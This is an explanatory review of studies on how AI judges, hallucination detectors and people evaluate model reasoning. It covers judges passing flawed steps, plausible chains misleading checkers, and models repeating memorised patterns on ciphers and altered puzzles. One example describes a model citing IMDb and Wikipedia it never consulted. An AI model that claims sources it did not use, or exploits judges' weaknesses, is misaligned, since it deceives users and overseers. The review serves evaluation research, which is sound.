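The judge caught the mistake about Tim's subscriptions by recalculating the price. A judge can also solve the whole problem and check only whether the final answers match. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) designed a test to expose this shortcut in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*. They took maths problems with correct solutions and damaged the reasoning but kept the right answer. They deleted or shuffled steps, replaced the argument with a circular one, or removed a fact from the problem that the solution still used.

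Nine reasoning models graded the solutions from 0 to 3, with instructions and six examples showing that such flaws should lower the grade. Sun and colleagues counted a flaw as caught if the grade was below 3. OpenAI's o1 caught 25.2% of them, GPT-5 caught 51.6%, and Claude Fable 5 did best with 83.4%. Yet all nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems, and they caught at least 97.4% of solutions in which both the reasoning and the answer were wrong.

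A judge that passes these damaged solutions is still right about the answer, so the low scores matter mainly when the steps themselves need to be right, as in a proof or a student's homework. The scores also mean that a judge's approval of a correct answer is weak evidence that the reasoning behind it is sound.

According to a model's classification of their reasoning, the judges often solved the problem first, then either overlooked the flaw or noticed something odd and explained it away. The classifications matched human labels on only 74% of 100 samples, so the exact proportions are uncertain. An experiment on open models provides stronger evidence. When Sun and colleagues replaced the internal activations produced by the right answer with those produced by a wrong one, many of the verdicts flipped. The final answer was therefore influencing how the judge rated the steps.

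Some of the flaws are debatable. In one problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The circular solution cites a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and asserts that there are 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited it with the equation *t* + 2*t* = 60. That equation isn't in the solution, but the statement that 20 and its double make up the 60 is, so a lenient teacher might agree with the grade.

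In the same study, 195 people caught 74.5% of the flaws, not much below the 80.8% of problems they solved. They worked only on items based on GSM8K, while the models also graded harder problems, so comparing the two groups directly favours the people. People were close to chance at noticing missing steps, which was also the models' weakest category.

Checking an answer by solving the problem again is riskier when the problem is hard for the judge. If the judge accepts only answers that match its own, it rejects a right answer whenever it makes a mistake, and accepts a wrong one whenever it makes the same mistake as the generator. Suppose the judge solves 60% of the hard problems that the generator got right. It then rejects 40% of the generator's right answers. If it also repeats the generator's error on a quarter of the problems the generator got wrong, its false acceptance rate is 25%,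 even if it appears to have checked each step carefully.

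## Showing the reasoning to the judge or the reader

A checker who sees only an answer has to know the subject or redo the work. Seeing the generator's reasoning could help, because a wrong date or an arithmetic error may show up in one of the steps. It could also mislead the checker, because reasoning that starts from an invented fact can still be coherent and convincing.

Tu and colleagues measured which effect is stronger in AI judges. Ten models judged answers to factual questions (Natural Questions and HotpotQA) and grade-school maths problems (GSM8K), and six of them also judged answers to harder maths problems (MATH500). Each judge saw every answer once alone and once with the reasoning behind it. The judges could reply only "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct, or "uncertain" if they were not, so a rejection can mean that the judge had doubts rather than that it thought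 the answer was wrong.

### Weaker and stronger judges on factual questions

Qwen3-8B answered only 23.2% of the Natural Questions correctly. When judging its own answers, it accepted 57.8% without seeing the reasoning and 88.0% after seeing it. The table compares this judge with five of the others and again converts the published shares of all answers into error rates.

| Judge | False acceptance, without → with reasoning | False rejection, without → with | Agreement with the truth | Balanced accuracy |
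|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% | 58.2% → 33.2% | 67% → 55% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58% → 74% | 6% → 6% | 54.0% → 41.4% | 68% → 60% |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 19% → 57% | 25% → 15% | 79.4% → 52.8% | 78% → 64% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% | 74.0% → 74.0% | 79% → 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% | 63.4% → 76.2% | 73% → 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% | 75.8% → 84.0% | 81% → 74% |

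All seven judges from the Qwen, Llama and GLM families accepted more wrong answers when they saw the reasoning. One of those answers named Amanda Kessel as the girl in the video for Green Day's song "21 Guns", but the reference answer is Lisa Stelly. The reasoning put the song on the wrong album and then described Kessel as a fan with a connection to the band. A judge without information about the video finds nothing in this reasoning that contradicts the answer.

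Reasoning can also give a judge a hint of a mistake that the answer alone would not. The generator was asked when Toyota first came to the United States and answered 1958, but it wrote in its reasoning that some sources might give 1957, the reference answer.

As judges, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted far fewer wrong answers when the reasoning was included. Claude switched from accepting a wrong answer to rejecting it in 16.6% of all cases, and from rejecting to accepting in only 0.6%. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, including the reasoning turned a correct rejection into a false acceptance in 34.0% of cases.

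But when shown the reasoning, Claude also rejected 44% of the right answers, up from 9%. Its agreement with the truth still rose because more than three quarters of the answers were wrong, which favors a stricter judge. With the same error rates, showing Claude the reasoning would raise agreement only if fewer than about 38% of the answers were right. If half were right, agreement would equal balanced accuracy, so it would fall from 81% to 74%.

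Of the answers Claude accepted, 49% were right when it saw only the answers and 69% when it also saw the reasoning. Someone willing to discard or recheck many good answers might prefer this stricter judge. With Qwen3-8B as judge, the share fell from 34% to 25%, so its approval was less reliable when it saw the reasoning.

The trade-off was similar for GPT-4o on HotpotQA, where it accepted 16% of the wrong answers instead of 21% but rejected 38% of the right ones instead of 21%.

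Tu and colleagues also had models judge their own answers immediately after giving them. On another sample of Natural Questions, Qwen3-14B approved 71.5% of its answers this way. When it judged the same answers separately, it approved 70.9% with the reasoning in view and 60.2% without it.

### Why the results look better in maths

On GSM8K, seeing the reasoning raised agreement with the truth for all ten judges. But nine of them accepted more wrong answers than they did without it, and one accepted the same number.

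Agreement with the truth rose because Qwen3-8B had solved 94% of the problems and most judges accepted nearly everything once they saw the reasoning. Eight of the ten judges reached agreement rates between 92.4% and 95.0%.

Part of the gain is real, because the judges rejected fewer correct solutions. GLM-4-Z1-32B rejected 57% of correct answers when it saw only the answer, but 13% when it also saw the working. That would help someone whose main problem is needless rejections, but the overall score is a poor measure of how well the judges catch mistakes.

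A more demanding test used 140 answers to MATH500 problems, half of them wrong. Showing the reasoning now lowered agreement for five of the six judges. Qwen3-14B accepted 34% of the wrong answers without the reasoning and 87% with it, so its agreement dropped from 80.0% to 56.4%. GPT-4o was the best judge in both conditions, but it also accepted more wrong answers with the reasoning, six of the 70 instead of one. Agreement rose only for Llama 3.1 8B, from 52.9% to 63.6%, mostly because it rejected two right answers instead of 14.

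### When a stronger model wrote the reasoning

The strong judges did well on Natural Questions when they read reasoning by Qwen3-8B, a small model. They did much worse when the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, which answered 46.4% of the questions correctly.

| Judge | False acceptance without reasoning | False acceptance with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 87% |
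| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% | 63% |

Claude's agreement with the truth fell from 90.0% to 55.8%. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's reasoning is so plausible and well organised that it misleads even strong judges, though they did not measure its quality separately.

Claude's exact rates warrant some caution. Without seeing any reasoning, it rejected 9% of the right answers from Qwen3-8B but 71% of those from Qwen3-32B. Differences in which questions the two generators answered correctly seem unlikely to explain so large a gap, so Claude's threshold for a "certain" verdict may have shifted between runs. The rise in false acceptance with DeepSeek's reasoning is harder to explain this way, because it appeared in all four judges in the table.

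These results mean that testing a judge with one generator doesn't settle whether to show it the reasoning. Seeing the reasoning can make the same judge stricter with one generator and more likely to accept wrong answers from another.

### Interrupting the reasoning with irrelevant facts

Tu and colleagues tested what the judges respond to by inserting four sentences of general knowledge into the reasoning, such as the fact that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. These sentences were true but irrelevant to the question, so they broke the flow without changing the argument. In other versions, some of the sentences were false, such as one giving the orbit as 100 days. The table gives the share of all answers that four judges accepted. In this sample, 44.8% of the answers were right.

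| Judge | Answer only | Original reasoning | True sentences at the start | True sentences at the end | One false sentence, at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0% | 91.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.8% | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.4% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 48.6% | 18.4% | 39.2% | 13.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2% | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 1.0% |

Irrelevant sentences made most judges much less willing to accept an answer, especially when they came at the start. Making one sentence false usually lowered the pass rate a little further, but making more of them false had no consistent effect.

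With the true sentences inserted, GPT-4o accepted only 18.4% of the answers, so it must have rejected at least 59% of the right ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 must have rejected at least 98% of them. The lower pass rates therefore don't mean that the judges became better at spotting wrong answers. The inserted sentences had no bearing on whether the answers were right. The judges were reacting to the text's coherence, which is a poor guide to correctness when a wrong chain of thought can be as coherent as a right one.

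### Automatic detectors

Some hallucination detectors look for made-up answers without reading them as a judge would. They use signals such as the model's token probabilities, its internal activations, the agreement between its repeated answers, or its stated confidence. Written reasoning can affect all of these signals.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested eight hallucination detectors on answers from four open models, most of them with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It scored each detector by AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would score 50%.

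The effect was clearest on multiple-choice questions, where the detector was the probability of the chosen option. On a set of science questions, reasoning before answering raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B from 67.4% to 87.9%, but lowered the detector's AUROC from 78.2% to 70.2%. Without reasoning, the model tended to give its wrong answers a lower probability, but after reasoning it put nearly all the probability on one option, right or wrong. A judge's scores also bunch around a single value once it has written an explanation supporting that value.

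In the larger experiment, on factual questions and news summaries, the AUROC fell in 440 of 768 combinations of model, prompt, detector and test. That is 57%, and about half would fall by chance if reasoning made no difference, so the overall effect is modest. Some of the decline may also occur because reasoning corrects the mistakes a model was unsure about. The remaining mistakes would then be harder to detect even if the reasoning did not obscure them.

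Some detectors were affected more than others. The AUROC fell in 68 of 96 combinations for a detector that asks the model whether its other answers support the one it gave. It fell in 48, no more than expected by chance, for a detector that measures how much the internal states behind repeated answers vary.

A model was asked to name Walter Matthau's first film. When prompted to break the problem into parts, it cited "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia", which it had not consulted, and its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0 although its answer was wrong. When Cheng and colleagues sampled repeated answers, the correct film, *The Kentuckian*, appeared in 3 of 15 samples for one detector and 1 of 20 for another. Repeated samples can therefore still disagree after the model has stopped expressing doubt.

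### People judging answers they cannot check

A person reading the reasoning is in much the same position as an AI judge, particularly on a subject they know only a little about. For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited 125 high-school graduates to judge DeepSeek R1's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew some maths, physics and chemistry but could rarely solve the problems themselves. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct verdict.

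The participants were divided into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers, and the others also saw one of the following:

- R1's full reasoning.
- A summary of that reasoning by another model.
- An argument for the answer, which another model wrote afterwards.
- Arguments for and against the answer, also written afterwards.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct verdicts |
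|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

The abstract says that reasoning traces increase acceptance of both correct and incorrect answers. The results support this for the one-sided argument, which raised acceptance of both, but not for the full reasoning, which raised acceptance of correct answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of incorrect ones unchanged. Palod and colleagues also measure "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, in the group that saw no explanation, and was 41.9% in the group that saw the full reasoning.

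Full reasoning therefore helped people recognise right answers but did not help them catch wrong ones. When people saw arguments for and against, they judged the same share of answers correctly, but their accuracy was more balanced between right and wrong answers, and they accepted wrong answers least often.

Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 verdicts, so a difference of less than about 14 points between two groups could easily be chance. The drop from 54.2% to 46.9% is only 7.3 points. The paper reports no significance tests for these comparisons, and the uncertainty is even larger because verdicts by the same person are not independent. Showing arguments on both sides is a promising aid, but this experiment doesn't establish that it works.

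A reader also can't count on the argument against an answer to identify an actual error. For one integral that R1 had solved correctly, the argument against the solution listed mistakes someone might have made, such as a sign error in integration by parts. Such a list may mainly remind the reader that a fluent solution can be wrong. Asking for one takes little effort, and a reader who can follow the objections can check each of them against the solution.

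Readers judged R1's answers less accurately when they said its full reasoning had helped them understand how it reached an answer. They accepted 86.7% of those answers and gave a correct verdict 55.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they said the reasoning hadn't helped. Readers may have taken confusing reasoning as a sign of error, since R1 was wrong on most of the problems where they said it hadn't helped. They also rated the full reasoning as less helpful for understanding R1 than the one-sided argument, although a different model had written that argument without seeing how R1 reached its answer.

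### Finding an error in the steps

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, asked whether the layout of the reasoning matters. GPT-5 solved arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats, and the researchers kept only the problems it got right in all six. They inserted a single error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, into some of the solutions. Fifty people, recruited through announcements in university classes, looked for the step with the error. Reporting an error in an unaltered solution counted as a false alarm.

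| Format | Located the inserted error | False alarms | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plain chain of thought | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Several chains and a vote | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| Series of subproblems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| General template, then solution | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

People most often preferred the format with a plan, but found the error in it only 57.1% of the time. Plain step-by-step reasoning did best on both measures, possibly because a plan gives the reader more text to read but contains none of the calculations that need checking.

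The differences in false alarm rates are less reliable than they look because each format received at most 50 verdicts, split between altered and unaltered solutions. Rates of 7.7% and 20.8% could come from 2 false alarms in 26 verdicts and 5 in 24. The gap between the plain chain and the plan in locating errors is too large to dismiss because of the small sample.

Other features of the design make it hard to rank all six formats. Each person saw the same problem in every format, so they could learn the correct solution from one version and use it to check the next. Lim and colleagues randomised the order, which spreads this advantage across formats, but everyone's scores are still higher than they would be for a single solution. For factual questions, the researchers inserted errors only in the subproblem and template formats, so those two also had a different mixture of tasks. A direct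 answer also has few steps in which to locate an error.

Even so, people can find mistakes in written reasoning when the problem is easy enough for them. The arithmetic was at grade-school level, and the factual questions came with the text needed to check them.

### Flawed explanations and confident wording

Accepting an answer despite a flawed explanation can be right. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, showed 68 people answers to factual questions, accompanied by either sound or flawed reasoning. In the published example, the question is whether Miami is on the American West Coast, and both versions give the correct answer, "No". The flawed version first places Miami in California, then on the Atlantic.

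People accepted the answer 94% of the time when the reasoning was sound and 86% of the time when it was flawed. If the other questions were like the Miami example, the answers people rejected because of flawed reasoning were right. In that case, the experiment shows that readers notice some flaws, but it can't show whether noticing them helps readers catch wrong answers.

The researchers also added a sentence about the model's confidence to some explanations. They assigned these sentences independently of whether the reasoning was sound. People accepted 96% of the answers when the sentence expressed certainty, 91% when there was no such sentence, and 84% when it expressed doubt. This 12-point range is larger than the difference in acceptance between sound and flawed reasoning. Whether the reasoning appeared at once, after a delay or at the press of a button made no significant difference.

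### Solving problems with the reasoning in view

Many people use a model to help them reach their own answer rather than to judge the model's answer. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten logic questions in the style of the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Everyone had to consult a model at least once per question. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model would get five right and five wrong.

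| Shown by the model | Questions solved (of 10) | Own estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 1.74 |
| Full reasoning, then the answer | 5.46 | 7.91 | 2.44 |
| Summary and answer | 6.11 | 8.07 | 1.96 |

People who saw the full reasoning solved fewer questions than people in the other groups, but gave nearly the same estimates of how well they had done. Their greater overconfidence therefore came almost entirely from their lower scores.

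Two differences other than the full reasoning may have lowered those scores. GPT-5 doesn't reveal its full reasoning, so Fernandes and colleagues used a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, for that group. They also hid the model's answer behind a button until the reasoning had finished. The two models had scored equally on the ten questions beforehand, but people could ask follow-up questions, and a weaker model may have handled those less well.

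Comparing the summary with the answer alone is safer because both groups used GPT-5. The summary had no significant effect on how many questions people solved or how much they overestimated that number. But it raised their trust in the model from 3.61 to 3.83 on a five-point scale, and they found the interaction more interesting.

In all three groups, people were only 5 to 7 points more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, on a 100-point scale. About 21% of those shown full reasoning and 29% of those shown summaries said they worked out an answer first and then compared it with the model's, which gives a reader something to check the reasoning against. Another 35% and 28%, respectively, said they mostly took the model's answer. These figures come from people's own comments, so they don't show that comparing answers leads to better results.

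### Telling which steps mattered

A reader who wants to check a long chain efficiently would concentrate on the steps that later ones depend on. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can identify those steps in reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B about grade-school maths problems. To find out which sentences had an influence, they used this procedure:

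1. Split the reasoning into sentences and choose a later one as the target.
2. Delete one earlier sentence, keep the rest, and have the model write the target again, always choosing the most likely token.
3. If the new sentence means something different, count the deleted one as influential.

Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions about which earlier sentence in a model's reasoning had influenced a later target sentence. Each question offered four sentences, one of them influential, and showed how the target would have begun without that one. On average, people chose correctly 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. The most popular answer was correct on 40% of the questions. Accuracy was 37.8% for DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 20.9% for Qwen3-32B's.

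This definition of influence covers less than a checker needs to know. In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" counted as influencing the target sentence, "Each sprint is 60 meters". Deleting the influential sentence made the model start by considering what to work out first, but nothing suggests that it changed the total distance. A sentence that states a necessary number can also count as having no influence, because the model can still read the number in the question or in another sentence.

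Levy and colleagues therefore have good evidence that people can't predict how a model will continue when a sentence is missing. This evidence doesn't show whether people can tell which calculation an answer depends on, or whether a model's reasoning reflects the real cause of its answer. The models had solved every problem in the test, so there were no wrong answers to catch.

### What the experiments with people have in common

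The five experiments used different tasks, and only two gave people a mix of right and wrong answers and compared those who saw reasoning with those who saw none.

| Experiment | People | Task | Wrong final answers included | Comparison with the answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palod and colleagues | 125 | Accept or reject an exam answer | Yes, half | Yes |
| Fernandes and colleagues | 559 | Solve logic questions with a model's help | Yes, half | Yes |
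| Lim and colleagues | 50 | Find the step with an inserted error | Not tested separately | Partly, through the direct format |
| Sun, Wei and colleagues | 68 | Accept or reject a factual answer | Not in the published example | No |
| Levy and colleagues | 80 | Pick the sentence that affected a later one | No | No |

Seeing the full reasoning did not make people better at dealing with the model's mistakes in either of the first two experiments. People accepted wrong exam answers just as often with it as without it, and scores on the logic questions were lower when they saw it, though possibly for other reasons. Summaries made little difference to accuracy in either experiment. The result for summaries matters more in practice, because the strongest commercial models usually show only a summary.

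People did far better at finding inserted errors, most likely because they could check the individual steps. Someone who can multiply will notice a wrong product, but someone who has never integrated by parts can judge a solution that uses it only by its tone and tidiness. The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this explanation. None of them varied the reader's ability to check a step while keeping the problems the same, or let people look up the facts the reasoning relied on.

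## When reasoning repeats a learned pattern instead of correcting it

A reader can check every step of a chain and still accept a wrong answer if the chain solves a slightly different problem from the one in the question. This is most likely when the question resembles something common in training text. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tests models and people on 30 pairs of riddles. In one of the originals, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which needs no trick because Monday is three days after Friday. A model that has learned the original may still answer that Friday is the horse's name.

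Writing the reasoning first doesn't necessarily prevent this, because the same model writes the reasoning and the answer. If the first line of the chain identifies the question as the riddle about the horse, the later steps build on that line and can be consistent with one another even if that line is wrong.

Taking a vote among several reasoning chains makes matters worse. If nine chains in ten start from the familiar riddle and give the horse as the answer, while the tenth counts the days, the vote selects the horse.

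| Chains sampled | Majority is right | At least one chain is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 41% |
| 21 | About 1 time in 740,000 | 89% |

The wrong chains all make the same mistake, so the vote is nearly unanimous and looks like a sign of confidence. The right answer usually appears in at least one of the 21 chains, so a checker that could recognise it would do far better than counting votes.

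A model could also change its approach partway through a chain. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) looked for such changes in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, counting one only if the text contained both a verbal cue and a real change of plan. Only a minority of chains had one, and those chains were typically less accurate than the rest. The changes may not have caused the errors, since models probably change plans more often on problems that are hard for them. But chains that start badly would have to recover often for the vote to pick the right answer. If one in ten of the bad starts in the riddle example recovered, the share of right chains would rise only from 10% to 19%.

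### Likely words and common tasks

The riddle is an extreme case of a general tendency. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that because language models are trained mainly to predict the next word of internet text, probability should affect their accuracy even on tasks with a single right answer, where it ought to be irrelevant. They predicted that models would do better when the task is common, when the right answer is likely text, and, to a lesser degree, when the input is likely text. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, and the table gives some of GPT-4's results.

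| What varied | Task | More probable case | Less probable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | Decoding a simple cipher | 51% | 13% |
| The right answer | Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| The task | Translating into a common or rare variant of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| The input | Encoding a sentence in a simple cipher | 21% | 11% |

GPT-4 gave the right answer, 622.4, when asked to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, which is no harder, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2. It also counted 30 letters correctly, but when there were 29, a number that appears much less often in text, it answered 30 again.

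The cipher in these experiments is a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Internet forums often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, and that shift is over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. Given the same sentence with a shift of 12, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". Both outputs are fluent English, so someone who sees only the output has no reason to suspect that the second is wrong.

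### Separating patterns from reasoning in a cipher

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, examined whether the pattern persists when a model writes out its steps. They gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B a worked example of decoding a word one letter per line. The test words had seven letters and were grouped into five levels of probability, as assigned by an older model, GPT-2, from real words like "shrines" to strings like "xcbrouw". Each model decoded them at every shift from 1 to 25.

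GPT-4 scored zero at most shifts without written steps and averaged 32% with them. When Prabhakar and colleagues told it to work out each letter silently and write an asterisk in its place, accuracy fell back to about the level without steps, so the improvement depended on writing the letters out.

The errors had three separate causes:

- **Noise.** Accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25. Moving back 25 places is the same as moving forward one, so the effort per letter for a shift of *n* is the smaller of *n* and 26 − *n*. GPT-4 apparently used both directions and sometimes confused them.
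- **Memorisation.** Accuracy jumped at a shift of 13, even though it needs the most effort of all.
- **Probability.** At that shift, GPT-4 decoded 70% of the most probable words and 26% of the least probable.

A statistical model that included all of these factors at once found a significant effect for each.

The written letters also show where probability interferes. If the steps give S, T, A and Z, the answer should be STAZ, but a model may write STAY because STAY is a word. The table divides GPT-4's attempts, 100 in each row, by whether the letters in the chain were right and whether the final answer was right.

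| Words | Shift | Both right | Letters right, answer wrong | Letters wrong, answer right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | 4 | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| Probable | 13 | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| Improbable | 4 | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| Improbable | 13 | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

With probable words at a shift of 4, GPT-4 got the letters right in 26 attempts and the answer right in 53, so its tendency to produce real words helped much more often than it hurt. With improbable words, it got the letters right 21 times but then gave a wrong answer in 14 of those attempts. Wrong letters led to a right answer more often at a shift of 13, perhaps because GPT-4 could also decode that cipher directly from memory.

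A reader who joined the letters and compared the result with the final answer would catch those 14 wrong answers without decoding anything. The same check would flag the 34 probable words that GPT-4 got right even though its letters spelled something else, so a mismatch is a reason to recheck the answer but doesn't prove it wrong.

That check is possible only if the model writes out the letters. In an example from *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o had to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3. It described the method correctly and then, without working through the letters, answered "ranker zlmqwe". The second word is right, but the first should be "rakibo", which GPT-4o had replaced with an English word.

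### Ciphers after reasoning training

Reasoning models do much better on these tasks, though the first one still showed the pattern. McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated part of the 2023 work with a preview version of OpenAI's o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). Its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

With o1, the gap between common and rare tasks had nearly closed. For example, it formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100% of the time and from the second letters 99.9% of the time. Because near-perfect scores could hide a difference, the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with *i*, o1 sorted the words into alphabetical order much more reliably than into reverse order. When the answers were less probable, it also decoded text shifted by 13 letters better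 than text shifted by 12.

According to token counts reported by OpenAI, o1 also used far more hidden reasoning tokens for the second-letter acronyms than for the first-letter ones, at almost equal accuracy. Part of the improvement may therefore come from generating more reasoning tokens where the learned pattern helps less.

*Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) reports a more recent test, in which models had to decode 25 words at each of the 25 shifts. With a step-by-step prompt, Llama 3.1 405B got 44.2% right and GPT-4o 79.5%. OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini scored 93.6% at low effort and 98.4% at high effort. These scores are averages over every shift, so rare shifts can't have been much of an obstacle for o3-mini, which is far behind current models. However, all the words came from the most probable group, so the test leaves out the improbable answers on which o1 had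 done worst.

In the same experiment, o3-mini's accuracy at high effort dropped to 24.6% when the prompt asked for a strategy first, mainly because of wrongly formatted answers. A reader could easily mistake such a low score for a failure of reasoning.

### Familiar puzzles with changed details

Ciphers are useful for experiments because researchers can vary one factor at a time, but few people need a model to decode them. Users are more likely to bring a problem that looks like a well-known one but differs in some detail.

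An early test of this kind changed the numbers in GSM8K problems and added irrelevant information. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) reports that both changes lowered the accuracy of common models. Irrelevant text may have become less of a problem since then. In the tests by Aravindan and Kejriwal, irrelevant remarks in a partly written solution lowered accuracy by at most 6%, even in the smallest models. However, remarks in a solution may be easier to ignore than remarks in the question.

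Malek and colleagues made their problems easier instead. They collected 97 well-known logic puzzles and changed a few characters in each so that the answer became obvious. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The solver must say whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour.

They can't. At each meeting, two colours lose one chameleon each and the third gains two, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by three. For one colour to take over, the other two must both reach zero, so their starting difference must be divisible by three. The differences here are 2, 2 and 4, and none of them is divisible by three.

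In the altered version there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. The purple and yellow chameleons can now pair up and all turn maroon. A model that reproduces the famous proof will answer "no", and a reader who knows the original may find the proof convincing. The quickest way to catch the mistake is to compare the numbers in the reasoning with those in the question.

The models, including reasoning models such as o1, o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did well on the original puzzles and poorly on the easy versions, often reusing steps from the harder solution. To test whether the models could solve the easy versions at all, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of them with a different setting. The chameleons became football fans who switch to a third team whenever fans of two different teams meet. Every model did better on the rewritten versions. The logic was the same, so recognition of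 the famous puzzle must explain at least part of the failure.

Models can also fail easy tasks for reasons other than repeating a learned answer. The same researchers asked models to count how often one letter appears in a short paragraph. Given five attempts per paragraph, OpenAI's o1 counted correctly at least once for every paragraph, GPT-4o for 15% of them and DeepSeek-R1 for 5%. R1 also reasons at length, so reasoning training alone doesn't explain o1's success. Models read text as tokens rather than individual letters, which probably explains more of this failure than a learned answer does.

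An altered puzzle can also be poorly worded. The cowboy riddle ends with "How is this possible?", which suggests a trick even when there isn't one, and a person might look for one too. Testing people on the same items, as *The Riddle Riddle* does, gives some idea of how misleading the wording is. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) rewrote the questions to reduce ambiguity. One annotator proposed a new final question, and the annotators then ran it on the models and looked for loopholes and unexpected but valid readings. One way for a riddle to pass was for the models to converge on the right answer for the right reasons. This makes the items clearer, but it may favour items that models can already solve, and so understate how often models fail.

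### Sentence forms tied to a subject

A model can also learn a pattern in the grammar of questions. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) describe a model that answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which is meaningless but has the same sequence of parts of speech. If geography questions in the training text tend to share a form, a model may learn to answer questions of that form with a country.

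To test this, they trained three sizes of the open model OLMo-2 on 21,606 facts from Wikipedia, giving each subject area its own sentence form. They then put the same facts into other forms, or kept the form and changed the words. The table shows how often the models gave the answer from training.

| Model size | Trained form | Another subject's form | Trained form, opposite meaning | Trained form, random words |
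|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 93% | 42% | 90% | 24% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 51% | 90% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 40% | 93% | 13% |

Putting questions in another subject's grammatical form cut accuracy by 41 to 54 points, while reversing their meaning hardly changed the answers. Larger models were no less affected. Random words broke the pattern in most cases, so the grammatical form was not enough by itself. The Paris example is more extreme than these results.

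The training sentences were also deliberately vague. A typical one says that X "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" Y. Because the words carried so little meaning, the form was one of the few clues to what kind of answer belonged there, which made it useful for a model to learn. The experiment shows that models can learn such a link, but ordinary text gives them many more clues.

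For models already in use, the evidence is weaker. Shaib and colleagues tested GPT-4o on labelling text as positive, negative or neutral, replacing words with synonyms in familiar and unfamiliar sentence forms. It scored 69% with familiar forms and 36% with unfamiliar ones. But they had classed a form as familiar if the model answered correctly with it, and as unfamiliar if it didn't. A form that already caused an error is likely to cause another when the synonyms change, so some gap would appear whatever the reason for the first error. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o results speculative because they couldn't confirm that its training had included the relevant data. Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% with both kinds of form.

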